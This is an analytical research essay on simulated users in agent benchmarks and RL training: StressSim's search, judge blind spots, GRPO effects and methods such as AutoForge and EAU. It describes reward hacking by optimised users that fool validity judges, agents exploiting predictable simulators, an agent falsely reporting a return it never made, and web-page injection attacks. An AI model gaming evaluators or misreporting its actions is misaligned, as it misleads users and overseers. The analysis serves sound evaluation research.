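Suppose a customer has two pending orders and the hidden goal is to cancel the first. A simulated user that earns a point whenever the agent fails could look for a real weakness by mentioning a detail late or referring back to something it said ten messages ago. This would work against some agents some of the time. The user could also give the second order's number. The agent finds that order, reads back the details, gets a "yes" and cancels it. The task reward is 0, so the user earns its point however good the agent is.

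If the agent succeeds with probability s against a difficult but faithful user, that user earns an average reward of 1 − s, while a user that makes a critical error always earns 1. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025), a study of τ-bench's retail tasks, gives the reason: "If the user model makes a mistake, no agent can fix it." Drifting therefore adds s to the user's average reward, and the incentive grows as agents improve. Drift can be rewarded without anyone intending it, because simulated users already make critical errors by accident and a search that selects only for score will keep whatever produced them.

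Some training systems weaken the incentive by rewarding the user for a target success rate instead of for failure. StressSim keeps the reward for failure and adds a penalty for invalid conversations.

### How the search works

GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, does three jobs on every turn. As the tracker, it records the status of each part of the goal, much as in Mehri and colleagues' method. As the planner, it reads the hidden goal, the conversation, the tracker's record and instructions on tactics. It then plans what the user should reveal, what tone to take, whether to end the conversation and whether to make a deliberate mistake. As the writer, it turns the plan into a message without seeing the conversation or the goal.

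The search changes only the planner's instructions and runs separately for every task and every agent. It is a genetic search, so it keeps a population of candidates, alters the best ones and discards the worst. A language model writes the first few sets of instructions, and each set is scored on one complete conversation with the agent. The model then writes new versions based on the best valid sets, their scores, the sub-tasks the agent failed and pieces of the dialogue. After four rounds and 20 conversations, the simulated user uses the highest-scoring set in the actual test.

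The instructions can be tailored to the type of task but must not contain facts about the specific task, such as order numbers. They can still come close to restating the goal. One set specifies when a customer should switch from a return to an exchange. Another has the planner accept a different refund method if the agent can provide neither the preferred one nor a transfer to a human. The planner therefore works from both the hidden goal and a second account of it, which the search can change.

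### The objective and its penalty

The score for a conversation is

R = −(1/m) Σ_j S_j − β(1 − v),

where m is the number of sub-tasks, S_j is 1 if the agent completed sub-task j and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one. Sharma and colleagues set β to 5. A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one between −6 and −5. The maximum, 0, goes to a user that passes as valid while the agent completes nothing.

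To count as valid, a conversation has to meet six conditions:

- Coverage: the user states, confirms or agrees to every piece of information the task needs before the agent supplies it.
- Naturalness: the user sounds like a plausible customer.
- Self-consistency: the user doesn't contradict what it said earlier.
- Progress: the user doesn't deliberately block the task once the agent has clarified what it reasonably can.
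- Non-repetition: the user doesn't keep making the same request or complaint.
- Goal-seeking: the user is really trying to achieve its assigned goal.

A language model judges coverage in one call and the other five conditions in another.

If the judge were perfect, any β above 1 would make drift pointless. Real judges make mistakes, so suppose this one catches a particular kind of drift with probability q. If the drift ruins every sub-task, its expected score at β = 5 is −5q. A faithful user scores −0.6 if the agent still completes 60% of the sub-tasks. Drift therefore scores higher when 5q < 0.6, or q < 12%. In general, the threshold is the share of sub-tasks the agent completes with the faithful user, divided by β. At the same 60%, it would be 30% for β = 2 and 6% for β = 10.

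StressSim's judge could still catch less than 12% of some kinds of drift, even though in a check by two people it caught 88% and 94% of the conversations they considered invalid. For example, a judge that catches 95% of nine equally common kinds of drift and none of a tenth catches about 86% overall, and an optimiser is likely to settle on the tenth.

### How the search selects the judge's mistakes

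The search scores each set of instructions on a single conversation, but the 12% threshold assumes that it compares average scores. If the user drifts and the judge misses it, that set gets a perfect 0 and the search never tests it again. If, for example, 10% of conversations contain drift that ruins the task and the judge misses one in ten of these, the chance that at least one of 20 conversations gets an undeserved perfect score is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

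The final test uses new conversations, which helps with this kind of luck, because a judge that missed some drift once will probably catch it the next time. But if the judge can't detect a certain kind of drift at all, instructions that cause that drift will do well in the search and pass the test too.

Sharma and colleagues also tried other values of β on MultiWOZ, with Kimi K2.6 as the agent. Lowering β from 10 to 2 reduced the agent's pass^4 from 0.420 to 0.340 and the share of conversations that were valid at the first attempt from 98% to 90%. They see this as the expected trade-off between pressure and validity. But in their published algorithm, β should hardly matter within this range, because the search uses only the ranking of conversations, and any β above 1 ranks every conversation judged invalid below every one judged valid. The drop in validity is four conversations out of 50,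 which could easily be chance. At any value, β has no effect on drift that the judge accepts, because the penalty is then zero.

A longer search made the user more effective. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent on the retail tasks, pass^4 was 0.168 after 10 conversations per task and 0.100 after 20. It didn't fall further after 40, but the chance of at least one success in four attempts dropped from 0.668 to 0.568. First-attempt validity was 100% at all three settings. These results could come from better tactics or from more chances to find a blind spot in the judge, and a validity score from the same judge can't distinguish between the two.

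### What happened to the agents' scores

Sharma and colleagues used 50 tasks each from MultiWOZ and from τ-bench's retail and airline domains. For every task they collected five conversations that the judge accepted. They discarded the others and tried again, up to 15 times per task. The table gives the retail results, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol, which they tested only on retail tasks.

| Agent | Success in one attempt, standard user | Success in one attempt, StressSim | pass^4, standard user | pass^4, StressSim | Valid at first attempt, standard user | Valid at first attempt, StressSim |
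|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8% | 24.0% | 0.076 | 0.000 | 86% | 90% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 0.320 | 0.000 | 90% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 0.320 | 0.100 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 33.2% | 0.296 | 0.112 | 96% | 100% |

The paper's main results are that pass^4 fell by 69% for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their single-attempt success fell by less, 35% and 31%, because pass^4 magnifies any loss that affects only some attempts. Across the three sets of tasks and the first three agents, single-attempt success fell by about 12 points on average. It hardly changed for GPT-5.4 nano on either τ-bench domain, where that agent already failed most tasks.

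Current models score surprisingly low with the standard user. This must be partly because Sharma and colleagues ran all the agents with little reasoning, but the simulated user may also contribute. GPT-5.4 nano plays the user, and the judge accepted between 86% and 96% of its standard retail conversations. Jain and Sandhu found that the larger GPT-5.4 mini followed all its instructions in only about 60% of conversations. The two checks differ, notably because Jain and Sandhu penalised premature disclosure, but a gap this wide suggests that StressSim's judge is fairly lenient.

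The judge also rated StressSim's users slightly more valid than the standard ones, at 95% against 93% on average. This rating isn't an independent measure, because the search had already picked instructions for each task that the same judge rated highly. An independent measure should show lower validity for StressSim's users, since difficult users are harder to keep on their goal. The effect seems to weaken when the agent changes. Instructions chosen against GPT-5.4 nano produced valid conversations 88% of the time with Gemini, compared with 100% for those chosen against Gemini itself.

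### The hand-written users, measured again

Sharma and colleagues ran the same check on the four hand-written users. These are the shares of retail conversations that were valid on the first attempt.

| Behaviour | With GPT-5.4 nano | With Kimi K2.6 | With Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable services | 64% | 96% | 80% |
| Digressions | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| Impatience | 46% | 94% | 92% |
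| Incomplete messages | 64% | 74% | 92% |

When Shim and colleagues ran their own check, 97% of conversations passed, but they looked only for missing information and used a different model to play the user. Sharma and colleagues call their measure goal alignment, though a user can fail it without changing goals. A customer who keeps returning to skiing, for example, may fail on progress, repetition or naturalness while still wanting the same bookshelf. Sharma and colleagues don't report which of the six conditions the hand-written users failed, so the lower figures don't show that these users gave up their goals half the time.

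The user's pass rate also depended heavily on the agent. With the same model playing the impatient user, it passed in 46% of conversations with GPT-5.4 nano and 94% with Kimi. A user whose anger depends on the agent's delays and failures will complain more to a weak agent, and the judge may count the complaints as repetition.

The comparison is also uneven because StressSim had 20 conversations per task to learn what the judge accepts, while the hand-written users had none. Even so, the hand-written user that requests unavailable services lowered Gemini's pass^4 on MultiWOZ to 0.160, compared with 0.620 for StressSim. Sharma and colleagues say that this user's strength on MultiWOZ came with a clear loss of validity. That is true with two of the agents, where it passed the validity check 80% and 84% of the time, but with Gemini it passed 98% of the time.

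### What the judge is able to see

To test the judge, two people labelled 100 conversations, about half of which it had accepted. Agreement was weakest on coverage, where κ (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.343 between the judge and one annotator and 0.736 between the judge and the other. Sharma and colleagues argue that the judge errs towards strictness, which is the safer mistake. They are right about coverage, because their precision and recall figures imply that the judge found missing information in 13 conversations, while one annotator agreed on only three of these and the other on eight. Neither annotator found a case that the judge had missed.

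On goal-seeking, which is closer to goal drift, the judge was too lenient twice as often as it was too strict. One annotator thought that 32 users weren't really pursuing their goal, and the judge had passed six of them. The other annotator counted 30, of which the judge had passed two. The sample contained only three or four cases of self-contradiction, too few to conclude much. Overall, the judge accepted 51 conversations, which would have counted towards an agent's score. One annotator rejected five of these (10%) and the other rejected three (6%).

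A more basic problem is that the prompt Sharma and colleagues print for the five behavioural conditions gives the judge the conversation but not the hidden goal. The judge therefore has to guess the goal from what the user says to decide whether the user is pursuing "the assigned task goal". The coverage prompt does list facts from the goal, but the judge uses it only to check which ones the user has mentioned. A user could mention them all and then agree to something the goal forbids, and neither prompt would have the judge compare that decision with the goal. The annotators used the same rubric, so their agreement with the judge shows that the judge applies the rubric well, but it is little evidence about drift that the rubric leaves out.

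Small departures from the hidden goal can be hard to spot even when the goal is available. In a τ-bench conversation from *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), Mei Davis asks for "cheaper" versions of the pet bed and the office chair, but the hidden goal is to get the cheapest. An agent that offers a slightly cheaper chair has done what Davis asked and may still fail. Large departures can also look ordinary. One fault that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted in simulated users replaces the goal and the intended product while keeping the conversation plausible. Running StressSim's judge on such planted faults would show directly how much drift it misses.

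### Three conversations that StressSim produced

Sharma and colleagues print three failures as representative, and they don't all support the claim that the user kept its goal.

In the clearest case, Isabella Johansson wants to return a kettle and a keyboard from an order that went to Texas by mistake, but keep the pet bed. She says this plainly and confirms the agent's summary. Kimi K2.6 then reports that it has submitted the return, although it never called the return tool. She asks about the return label in four more messages, which a strict judge might call repetitive, but nothing she said excuses the false report. A test with cooperative users could easily miss a fault like this.

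The second conversation, from MultiWOZ, is more doubtful. The user books a restaurant for six people at noon on Sunday. It also needs a train on Monday, but its next message asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" without mentioning a train. GPT-5.4 nano takes this as a change to the restaurant booking and moves the table to Monday at 17:00. A careful agent would have asked what the user meant, so this is partly a real failure. But the agent announces the new booking in its reply, and the user doesn't object. It books the train and leaves, although its instructions were to end the conversation only when its goals were complete. A customer who wanted lunch on Sunday would surely have objected, and the agent could then have tried to restore the booking.

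The third also involves Mei Davis, whose office chair arrived broken. She first asks to return it, then asks for an exchange instead, as the hidden goal instructs. She says she wants the same item. The agent, GPT-5.4 nano, replies that an exchange requires a different version and lists 11 chairs. Davis picks a black leather one with adjustable armrests in a message that opens with "chef's knife ready", a phrase unrelated to the rest of the conversation. The agent says it has ordered the black chair, but its tool call exchanges the broken chair for itself.

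The agent made a mistake here, but it may already have been unable to pass. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a study of how to train tool-using agents, includes the τ²-bench version of this task, in which an agent passed by exchanging the chair for a gray one. If StressSim's version had the same answer, the agent could not pass once Davis chose the black chair. The answer in the older benchmark may differ, since Cuadron and colleagues found two retail answer keys there that wrongly expected an item to be exchanged for itself, but the black chair wouldn't match that kind of key either.

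### Fair and unfair traps

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 summarise the tactics in the search's winning instructions, then grouped similar tactics and counted how many sets of instructions used tactics from each group.

| Tactic | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a detail or fallback until a later stage | 48% | 34% |
| Referring to earlier messages instead of repeating a value | 50% | 0% |
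| Asking for a ranked or relative option, such as the second cheapest | 36% | 0% |
| Testing whether the agent confuses identifiers, or an available action with a completed one | 24% | 8% |
| Combining several items, orders or actions | 0% | 18% |
| Changing or withholding intent when the agent asks for confirmation | 6% | 14% |
| Ordering requests so that an early action blocks a later one | 0% | 8% |
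| Typos and fragmented messages | 10% | 0% |

Most of these tactics are fair. An attentive agent can look back through the conversation when a user says "the same day as the restaurant", and it can ask for a detail that the user hasn't given. Two need a closer look, because they act at the point where a mistake becomes irreversible. Between 14% and 22% of the τ-bench instructions used at least one of them.

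It is fair for the simulated user to change its intent at confirmation only if the hidden goal calls for it, as in the task with the broken chair. In *Trajectory2Gym*, an agent that waited for Davis's confirmation could still make the exchange. Another agent submitted the return too early, and the shop's system then refused the exchange. That failure was the agent's fault, because it broke the rule about asking first. The user can fairly withhold its intent for a turn or two, but if it never says "yes", the agent cannot act.

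Order traps depend on how honestly the user answers. In another retail task from *Trajectory2Gym*, the customer wants a different laptop and a new delivery address for the same order. After an agent changed the laptop, the system rejected the new address, and the task reward was 0. Before changing any items, the agent in *The Art of Tool Interface Design* asks whether the customer also needs a new address. The agent can then pass if the user answers truthfully, but the task becomes impossible if the user says no, waits until the laptop has been changed and then asks for the new address. The coverage check might not flag this, because the user eventually states the address and the agent didn't supply it first.

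The table counts tactics in the instructions, so it doesn't show how often a user went too far. To find that out, someone would have to read the conversations alongside the hidden goals.

### How much of the fall could be drift

The human check allows a rough estimate of the effect of unwinnable conversations. If 10% of the accepted conversations with StressSim were unwinnable and none with the standard user were, this alone would lower Gemini's single-attempt success on the retail tasks from 58.8% to about 53%, which is less than a third of the fall to 38.4%. If the unwinnable conversations occurred at random, they would have a larger effect on pass^4, lowering it from 0.320 to about 0.21, which is half of the reported drop.

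Not every invalid conversation is unwinnable, and the standard user makes critical errors too, so the estimate is probably too high on those counts. It could still be much too low, because the optimised users' instructions were selected by a search for whatever the judge accepts, and Sharma and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 conversations came from those users. About 35% of the accepted conversations would have to be unwinnable to explain Gemini's entire fall in single-attempt success. That seems unlikely, but the check doesn't rule it out.

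The best evidence for StressSim comes from an experiment with a different purpose, in which Sharma and colleagues took instructions optimised against one agent and used them on another.

| Agent tested | Instructions optimised against | Success in one attempt | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None (standard user) | 58.8% | 0.320 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | 45.6% | 0.184 |
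| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Itself | 38.4% | 0.100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None (standard user) | 48.0% | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 nano | 48.8% | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.4% | 0.304 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Itself | 33.2% | 0.112 |

The StressSim paper concludes that each agent has its own weaknesses, so a fixed set of difficult users will miss many of them. The result is also relevant to drift, because it makes it hard to believe that simple critical errors by the simulated user caused most of the effect on Gemini. An error such as a wrong order number makes any agent fail, so instructions that worked by causing such errors should also have hurt GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions optimised against the other two agents did it no measurable harm, although with 50 tasks a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

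Drift that depends on the agent's replies could still be involved. Davis picked the black chair only after the agent said she couldn't have the same one, and an agent that handled the exchange differently might never have prompted that choice. Sharma and colleagues also didn't try the instructions optimised against GPT-5.6 Sol on any other agent, so the fall from 0.296 to 0.112 has less support than the fall for Gemini.

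For both agents, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The claim that StressSim preserves goals better than hand-written users is even less credible, because the judge that graded StressSim's validity had also chosen its instructions and filtered its test conversations. The judge never compared what the simulated user accepted with the goal it was given.

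## Users and environments that adapt while the agent is trained

StressSim only tests agents, so a simulated user that drifts from its goal can lower an agent's score but can't change the agent. In reinforcement learning, the user's errors can change the agent because they affect the rewards it learns from. Some systems also adapt the user or the tasks during training, which can make these errors more or less common depending on how it is done.

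### One spoiled attempt in a group of eight

Many tool-using agents are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the rewards within that group. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where R_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes the agent's messages and tool calls more likely if they come from an attempt with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative. In the basic version, every turn of a conversation gets the same advantage.

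Suppose an agent handles Mei Davis's request for a return and an exchange eight times and makes no mistakes. In seven conversations she chooses the return, as her hidden goal requires, and the reward is 1. In the eighth she asks for the exchange instead, the agent makes it, and the reward is 0. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125) ≈ 0.331. The seven successes each get an advantage of 0.125 / 0.331 ≈ +0.38, and the eighth attempt gets −0.875 / 0.331 ≈ −2.65.

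Training therefore discourages everything the agent did in the eighth conversation, including looking up the order, reading back the details and waiting for a "yes". Without the user's error, all eight rewards would have been 1, every advantage would have been 0, and the group would have had no effect on the agent. The penalty for each spoiled attempt is largest when errors are rare. If the user spoils two of the eight attempts, each spoiled attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, and if it spoils four, each gets −1.

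The τ²-bench audit found a critical error rate of 12% in retail. At that rate, about 64% of groups of eight attempts (1 − 0.88^8) contain at least one with a critical error. The later banking audit found a rate of 2.1%, which lowers the share to about 16%.

A common filter makes this worse. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) has its agent attempt each task eight times and skips the group if all the attempts succeed or all fail, because there are no differences to learn from. If the agent never fails by itself, every group that passes the filter contains a user error. As the agent improves, a growing share of its training therefore comes from the user's mistakes.

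Much of the damage cancels out. The seven successes have a combined weight of 7 × 0.38 ≈ 2.65, which balances the weight of the one failure, so training doesn't change the agent's behaviour on turns that were the same in all eight conversations. The effects on turns that differed by chance, for example in the wording of a question, average out over many groups, as long as the user's errors don't depend on what the agent does.

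A simulated user's errors sometimes depend on how the agent behaves. Teja and colleagues' simulated user lost its place far more often when the agent reported only success or failure than when it repeated the details. An agent trained with such a user would probably learn to repeat details, which real customers might welcome. But it might also learn to ask fewer questions, because every extra turn gives the user another chance to make a mistake.

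The agent's response to the drift doesn't cancel out either. In the eighth conversation the agent did what Davis asked and was penalised, but it would have earned a reward of 1 if it had processed the return anyway. Training can therefore teach an agent to override a customer's latest request, although it's unclear how often an agent would happen to try this.

### Leaving spoiled attempts out

AutoForge, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, tries to remove spoiled conversations before they affect the agent. A language model compares each conversation with the user's goal and checks whether the user gave false information, went beyond its goal or failed to answer a question properly. If so, AutoForge excludes the conversation from training. In the Davis example, this would leave seven successes, each with an advantage of 0, so the group would correctly have no effect.

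Cai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,078 tasks in ten synthetic environments, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user. The agent's training reward began to fall late in the run without the check and was more stable with it. They conclude that the agent had been penalized for correct actions because of the user's errors.

This is good evidence that errors by an ordinary simulated user can harm training, but it consists of only two reward curves. Cai and colleagues don't report benchmark scores for an agent trained without the check or say how many conversations the check removed. The judge's prompt also covers any mistake by the user, so it probably removes conversations with benign errors too. A judge that tended to attribute bad conversations to the user would do more harm, because it would remove conversations in which the agent itself failed.

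AutoForge also changes the advantage formula to divide by the standard deviation across all tasks in the same environment instead of the one within the group. If the agent succeeds in about half of all attempts there, that standard deviation is about 0.5, and the penalty for the spoiled attempt shrinks from −2.65 to −1.75.

The simulated user also affected the trained agent's test results. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1 as the simulated user in τ²-bench, the same agent's success rate rose from 76.3% to 90.4% in telecom and by 1.5 points in both retail and airline. The τ²-bench audit found critical errors in 6% of telecom conversations with a GPT-4.1 user, and those errors would account for about five of the 14 points. GPT-5 may also have been better at operating the phone.

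*From Self-Evolving Synthetic Data to Verifiable-Reward RL* (2026) describes another approach, which is to fine-tune the user model first, then train the agent on large batches to reduce the effect of variation in the user's behaviour. Large batches average out random errors but not errors that the agent's own behaviour causes.

More detailed rewards could even concentrate the damage on the wrong action. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a training system from Baidu, measures after every step how close the database is to the expected final state. If a step moves the database further away, the system subtracts the lost progress from that turn's advantage. This helps identify real mistakes in conversations that end well.

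But suppose a task requires changes to two records. The agent makes the first correctly, and then the user drifts and asks for a change to a third record. When the agent makes that change, measured progress falls from 0.5 to 0. The tool call gets a penalty of 0.5 on top of the low advantage for the whole conversation, although the agent did what the user asked.

### Rewards for a target success rate

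When the user or the environment also learns, the effect of its errors depends on what it is rewarded for. Rewarding it for every failure by the agent encourages drift, so StressSim adds a penalty for invalid conversations. Another option is to reward tasks of medium difficulty.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train two models together, one that writes tasks and one that solves them. If the agent succeeds in k of n attempts at a batch of similar tasks, its success rate is p̂ = k/n and the task writer's reward is

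R_env = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²),

where α is the target success rate, set to 0.5, and β controls how quickly the reward falls on either side of it. The task writer also doesn't learn from any batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target.

This deals well with impossible tasks, because their success rate of 0 gives them a low reward and the filter removes them. But it doesn't exclude drift. Suppose a simulated user were trained with the same reward, and its drift ruined half of its conversations with a perfect agent. The success rate would be 50%, so the user would earn the full reward of 1. A faithful user would earn less, because the agent would succeed every time.

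More generally, the expected success rate is (1 − c) × s, where c is the user's critical error rate and s is the agent's success rate without such errors. It matches the target when

c = 1 − α/s.

With a target of one half, the user maximizes its reward by making critical errors in 0% of conversations if s is 50%, 17% if s is 60%, 38% if s is 80%, and 50% if s is 100%. The incentive to drift grows as the agent improves, as it does with a reward for failure.

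A target success rate of one half still has an advantage over a reward for failure, because the user gains nothing by pushing the rate lower. The user can also reach the target honestly, by making the task harder but still possible. It earns the same reward whether it does this or drifts from its goal, so the outcome depends on which behaviour it learns first. Against a strong agent, that could easily be drift, because a critical error always makes the agent fail.

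Guo and colleagues justify the target of one half with a result about the size of the agent's updates. Under their assumptions, the average squared size of an update is roughly proportional to the variance of the reward. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, that variance is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5. But large updates don't necessarily improve the agent. If a perfect agent fails half the time because of random user errors, its updates are as large as possible, but on average it learns nothing from them.

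GenEnv has no simulated customer with a hidden goal, so it didn't test any of this. It improved a 7-billion-parameter model by up to 40.3 points on five benchmarks of tool use, planning and question answering. Its task writer also produces the specification for checking the agent's answer, so the nearest equivalent of drift would be a faulty answer key. If half the keys in a batch were wrong, a perfect agent would again succeed half the time. The system checks that an attempt can be scored but doesn't appear to check that the key is correct.

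### Rewards for turning success into failure

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, reward an adversary only for failures it causes itself. The adversary plants text in web pages to distract an agent from its task. The agent first attempts the task without interference, and the system saves these runs. It then replays each run up to a chosen step, inserts the planted text and lets the agent continue. Apart from a penalty for repetitive attacks, the adversary's reward is

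(successful runs that now fail) / (successful runs without the attack).

Tasks with no successful run are excluded, so the adversary gets no reward for a task that was impossible from the start or that the agent would have failed anyway.

The same reward could train a simulated user, but the user would also earn it by changing its goal. For example, one of the seven successful conversations with Mei Davis could be replayed up to the point where the agent has told her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. If her next message asks for the exchange instead of the return, the agent makes the exchange and the task reward drops from 1 to 0. The simulated user gets full credit because the agent succeeded before the change and failed after it.

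A fair attack earns credit only for the runs in which the agent falls for it. If that happens in 20% of the successful runs, the attack earns 0.2, while changing the goal always earns 1. Drifting again has the greatest advantage against the strongest agents. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't check whether the task is still feasible after the attack. In their system, the adversary writes only page content and can't change the agent's assigned goal, so this kind of drift can't occur.

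The replay could also make drift easier to detect. The two conversations are identical up to the altered message, so a judge given the hidden goal could start by comparing that message with the goal.

### EAU: a coding agent that revises the user

In *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for environment, agent and user, a separate coding agent supervises the training and adapts the simulated user. This "meta-agent", usually Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, reads the conversations and training statistics at regular intervals. It can then change the user's behaviour, the rewards, the length of conversations and some training settings while the run continues. It can also restart training, and it keeps notes for later runs.

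The simulated user is a language model in some conversations and a set of fixed rules in others. The rules map what the agent asks to a reply. In the runs with detailed records, each type played the user in half of the conversations. Rules are easier to control than a language model, but their replies are less varied.

The records come from two training runs on ColBench, where the agent writes a Python function from an incomplete request. The simulated user has the finished code and answers the agent's questions about it. These are the main faults involving the conversation with the user.

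| Setting | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of questions the agent must ask | The counter missed some questions, which left 41% of conversations deadlocked | Repaired the counter |
| Facts the user gives per reply, raised from 1 to 3 | The user gave away the reference solution in replies of 837 characters | Reversed the change |
| Interval between facts the user volunteers, cut from 10 to 5 | The agent succeeded more often, but its question rate fell from 40% to 26% | Reversed the change |
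| Limit on the number of facts revealed | Repeating a known fact didn't count towards the limit | No repair recorded |
| Filter for facts about the function's output | It blocked a different kind of fact from the one that leaked | No repair recorded |

The deadlock resembles a critical error because the conversation couldn't proceed properly whatever the agent wrote, but a faulty counter caused it. The other faults are leaks, two of which came from the meta-agent's own changes. None of the recorded faults involved a user changing its goal, although Cai, Zhang and colleagues mention changes of intent among the problems they want to solve.

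The leaks show that adapting the user to help the agent creates the opposite incentive from StressSim, since the easiest way to raise the agent's success is to have the user reveal more. The task reward wouldn't expose this problem, and in Jain and Sandhu's tests it also hardly changed with premature disclosure. The meta-agent detected the leaks because it also tracked how often the agent asked questions.

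EAU did much better than earlier methods on ColBench. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, it scored 0.600 on the stricter of the benchmark's two measures, compared with 0.439 for the best earlier method and 0.200 for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm that EAU builds on. On τ²-bench, EAU averaged slightly more than PPO (21.5% against 18.5%), but in retail it scored 18.1%, below an earlier method's 24.4%. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, played the user in the tests, so a leaky training user couldn't directly inflate these scores.

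It's unclear how much of the improvement came from fixing the user. Mixing rules with a language model, without the meta-agent, raised the ColBench score only from 0.200 to 0.213, which is well within the variation between evaluations. A general-purpose meta-agent without EAU's rules and instructions reached 0.207. Most of the recorded adjustments in the two runs had no clear benefit or were reversed. Cai, Zhang and colleagues didn't test the repaired counter separately, though it may have mattered a great deal. They also didn't match total computation across methods, and EAU used up to five training runs, including restarts.

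Spoiled attempts would also be a problem with PPO, which compares the reward with an estimate from a second model, called a critic, instead of with the rewards of a group of attempts. If the critic's estimate is 0.88 and the user makes the task impossible, the agent gets a reward of 0, which is still 0.88 below the estimate.

### When the agent exploits the user

Training can also go wrong when the simulated user keeps to its goal but is too predictable. Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. For example, an agent might learn that a certain way of asking makes a particular user model give extra hints, and so earn more reward without getting better at the task.

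Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The user's temperature was 0.1 in one run, which made its replies predictable, and 1.0 in the other. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards and improved faster.

They then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the user. In retail, the agent trained with the predictable user peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then got sharply worse. The other agent stayed stable or improved, and eventually overtook it. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the test user, the first agent did not decline.

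This is strong evidence that the first agent became too specialised in one user model. It's weaker evidence that the agent learned deliberate-looking tricks, because Zeng and colleagues don't identify any phrasing that it exploited. The agent may have had too little practice with other ways of talking. A user at a low temperature may also make fewer mistakes, which could explain the higher training reward without any such tricks.

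The same problem may affect LOGIGEN's main result, a rise from 40.7% to 79.5% on τ²-bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing, and that setup hid the problem in the experiment. The main training run was probably less affected because it used a temperature of 1.0, but a test with a different user model would be more convincing.

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, found the same weakness more generally. A single language model tends to give a few typical responses, and agents learn narrow strategies that work on those responses but carry over poorly to other simulated users and to real people.

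Zeng and colleagues suggest using several user models, varied personas and imperfect behaviour. Results from Phan and colleagues' MIMESIS suggest that variety can help. Simply making the user worse at communicating may not help, however. Masking the user's messages during training didn't help Bao and colleagues' agents, whether the masking rate was fixed, mixed or changed on a schedule.

Raising the temperature may also make the simulated user more likely to forget a condition or accept something that conflicts with its goal. A developer who raises it should measure the user's critical errors at the new setting.

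### Observed and inferred drift

None of these training studies measured whether a simulated user drifted more as it was optimised against an agent. AutoForge observed the effects of errors by a user that didn't change. EAU changed its user during training, but the faults it recorded were leaks and a deadlock. LOGIGEN observed agents adapting to a fixed user, as did Yu and colleagues. GenEnv and AdvSim2Real have no simulated customer, so the case for drift is inferred from their reward formulas.

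StressSim comes closest, because at least one conversation with its optimised users appears to contain drift, but the paper doesn't measure whether drift became more common during the search.

To test this directly, researchers could train the same simulated user with each kind of reward and have people who know the hidden goals count its critical errors at regular intervals. They could compare it with a second user that doesn't learn. If the inference is right, critical errors should become more common in the trained user, especially against strong agents.
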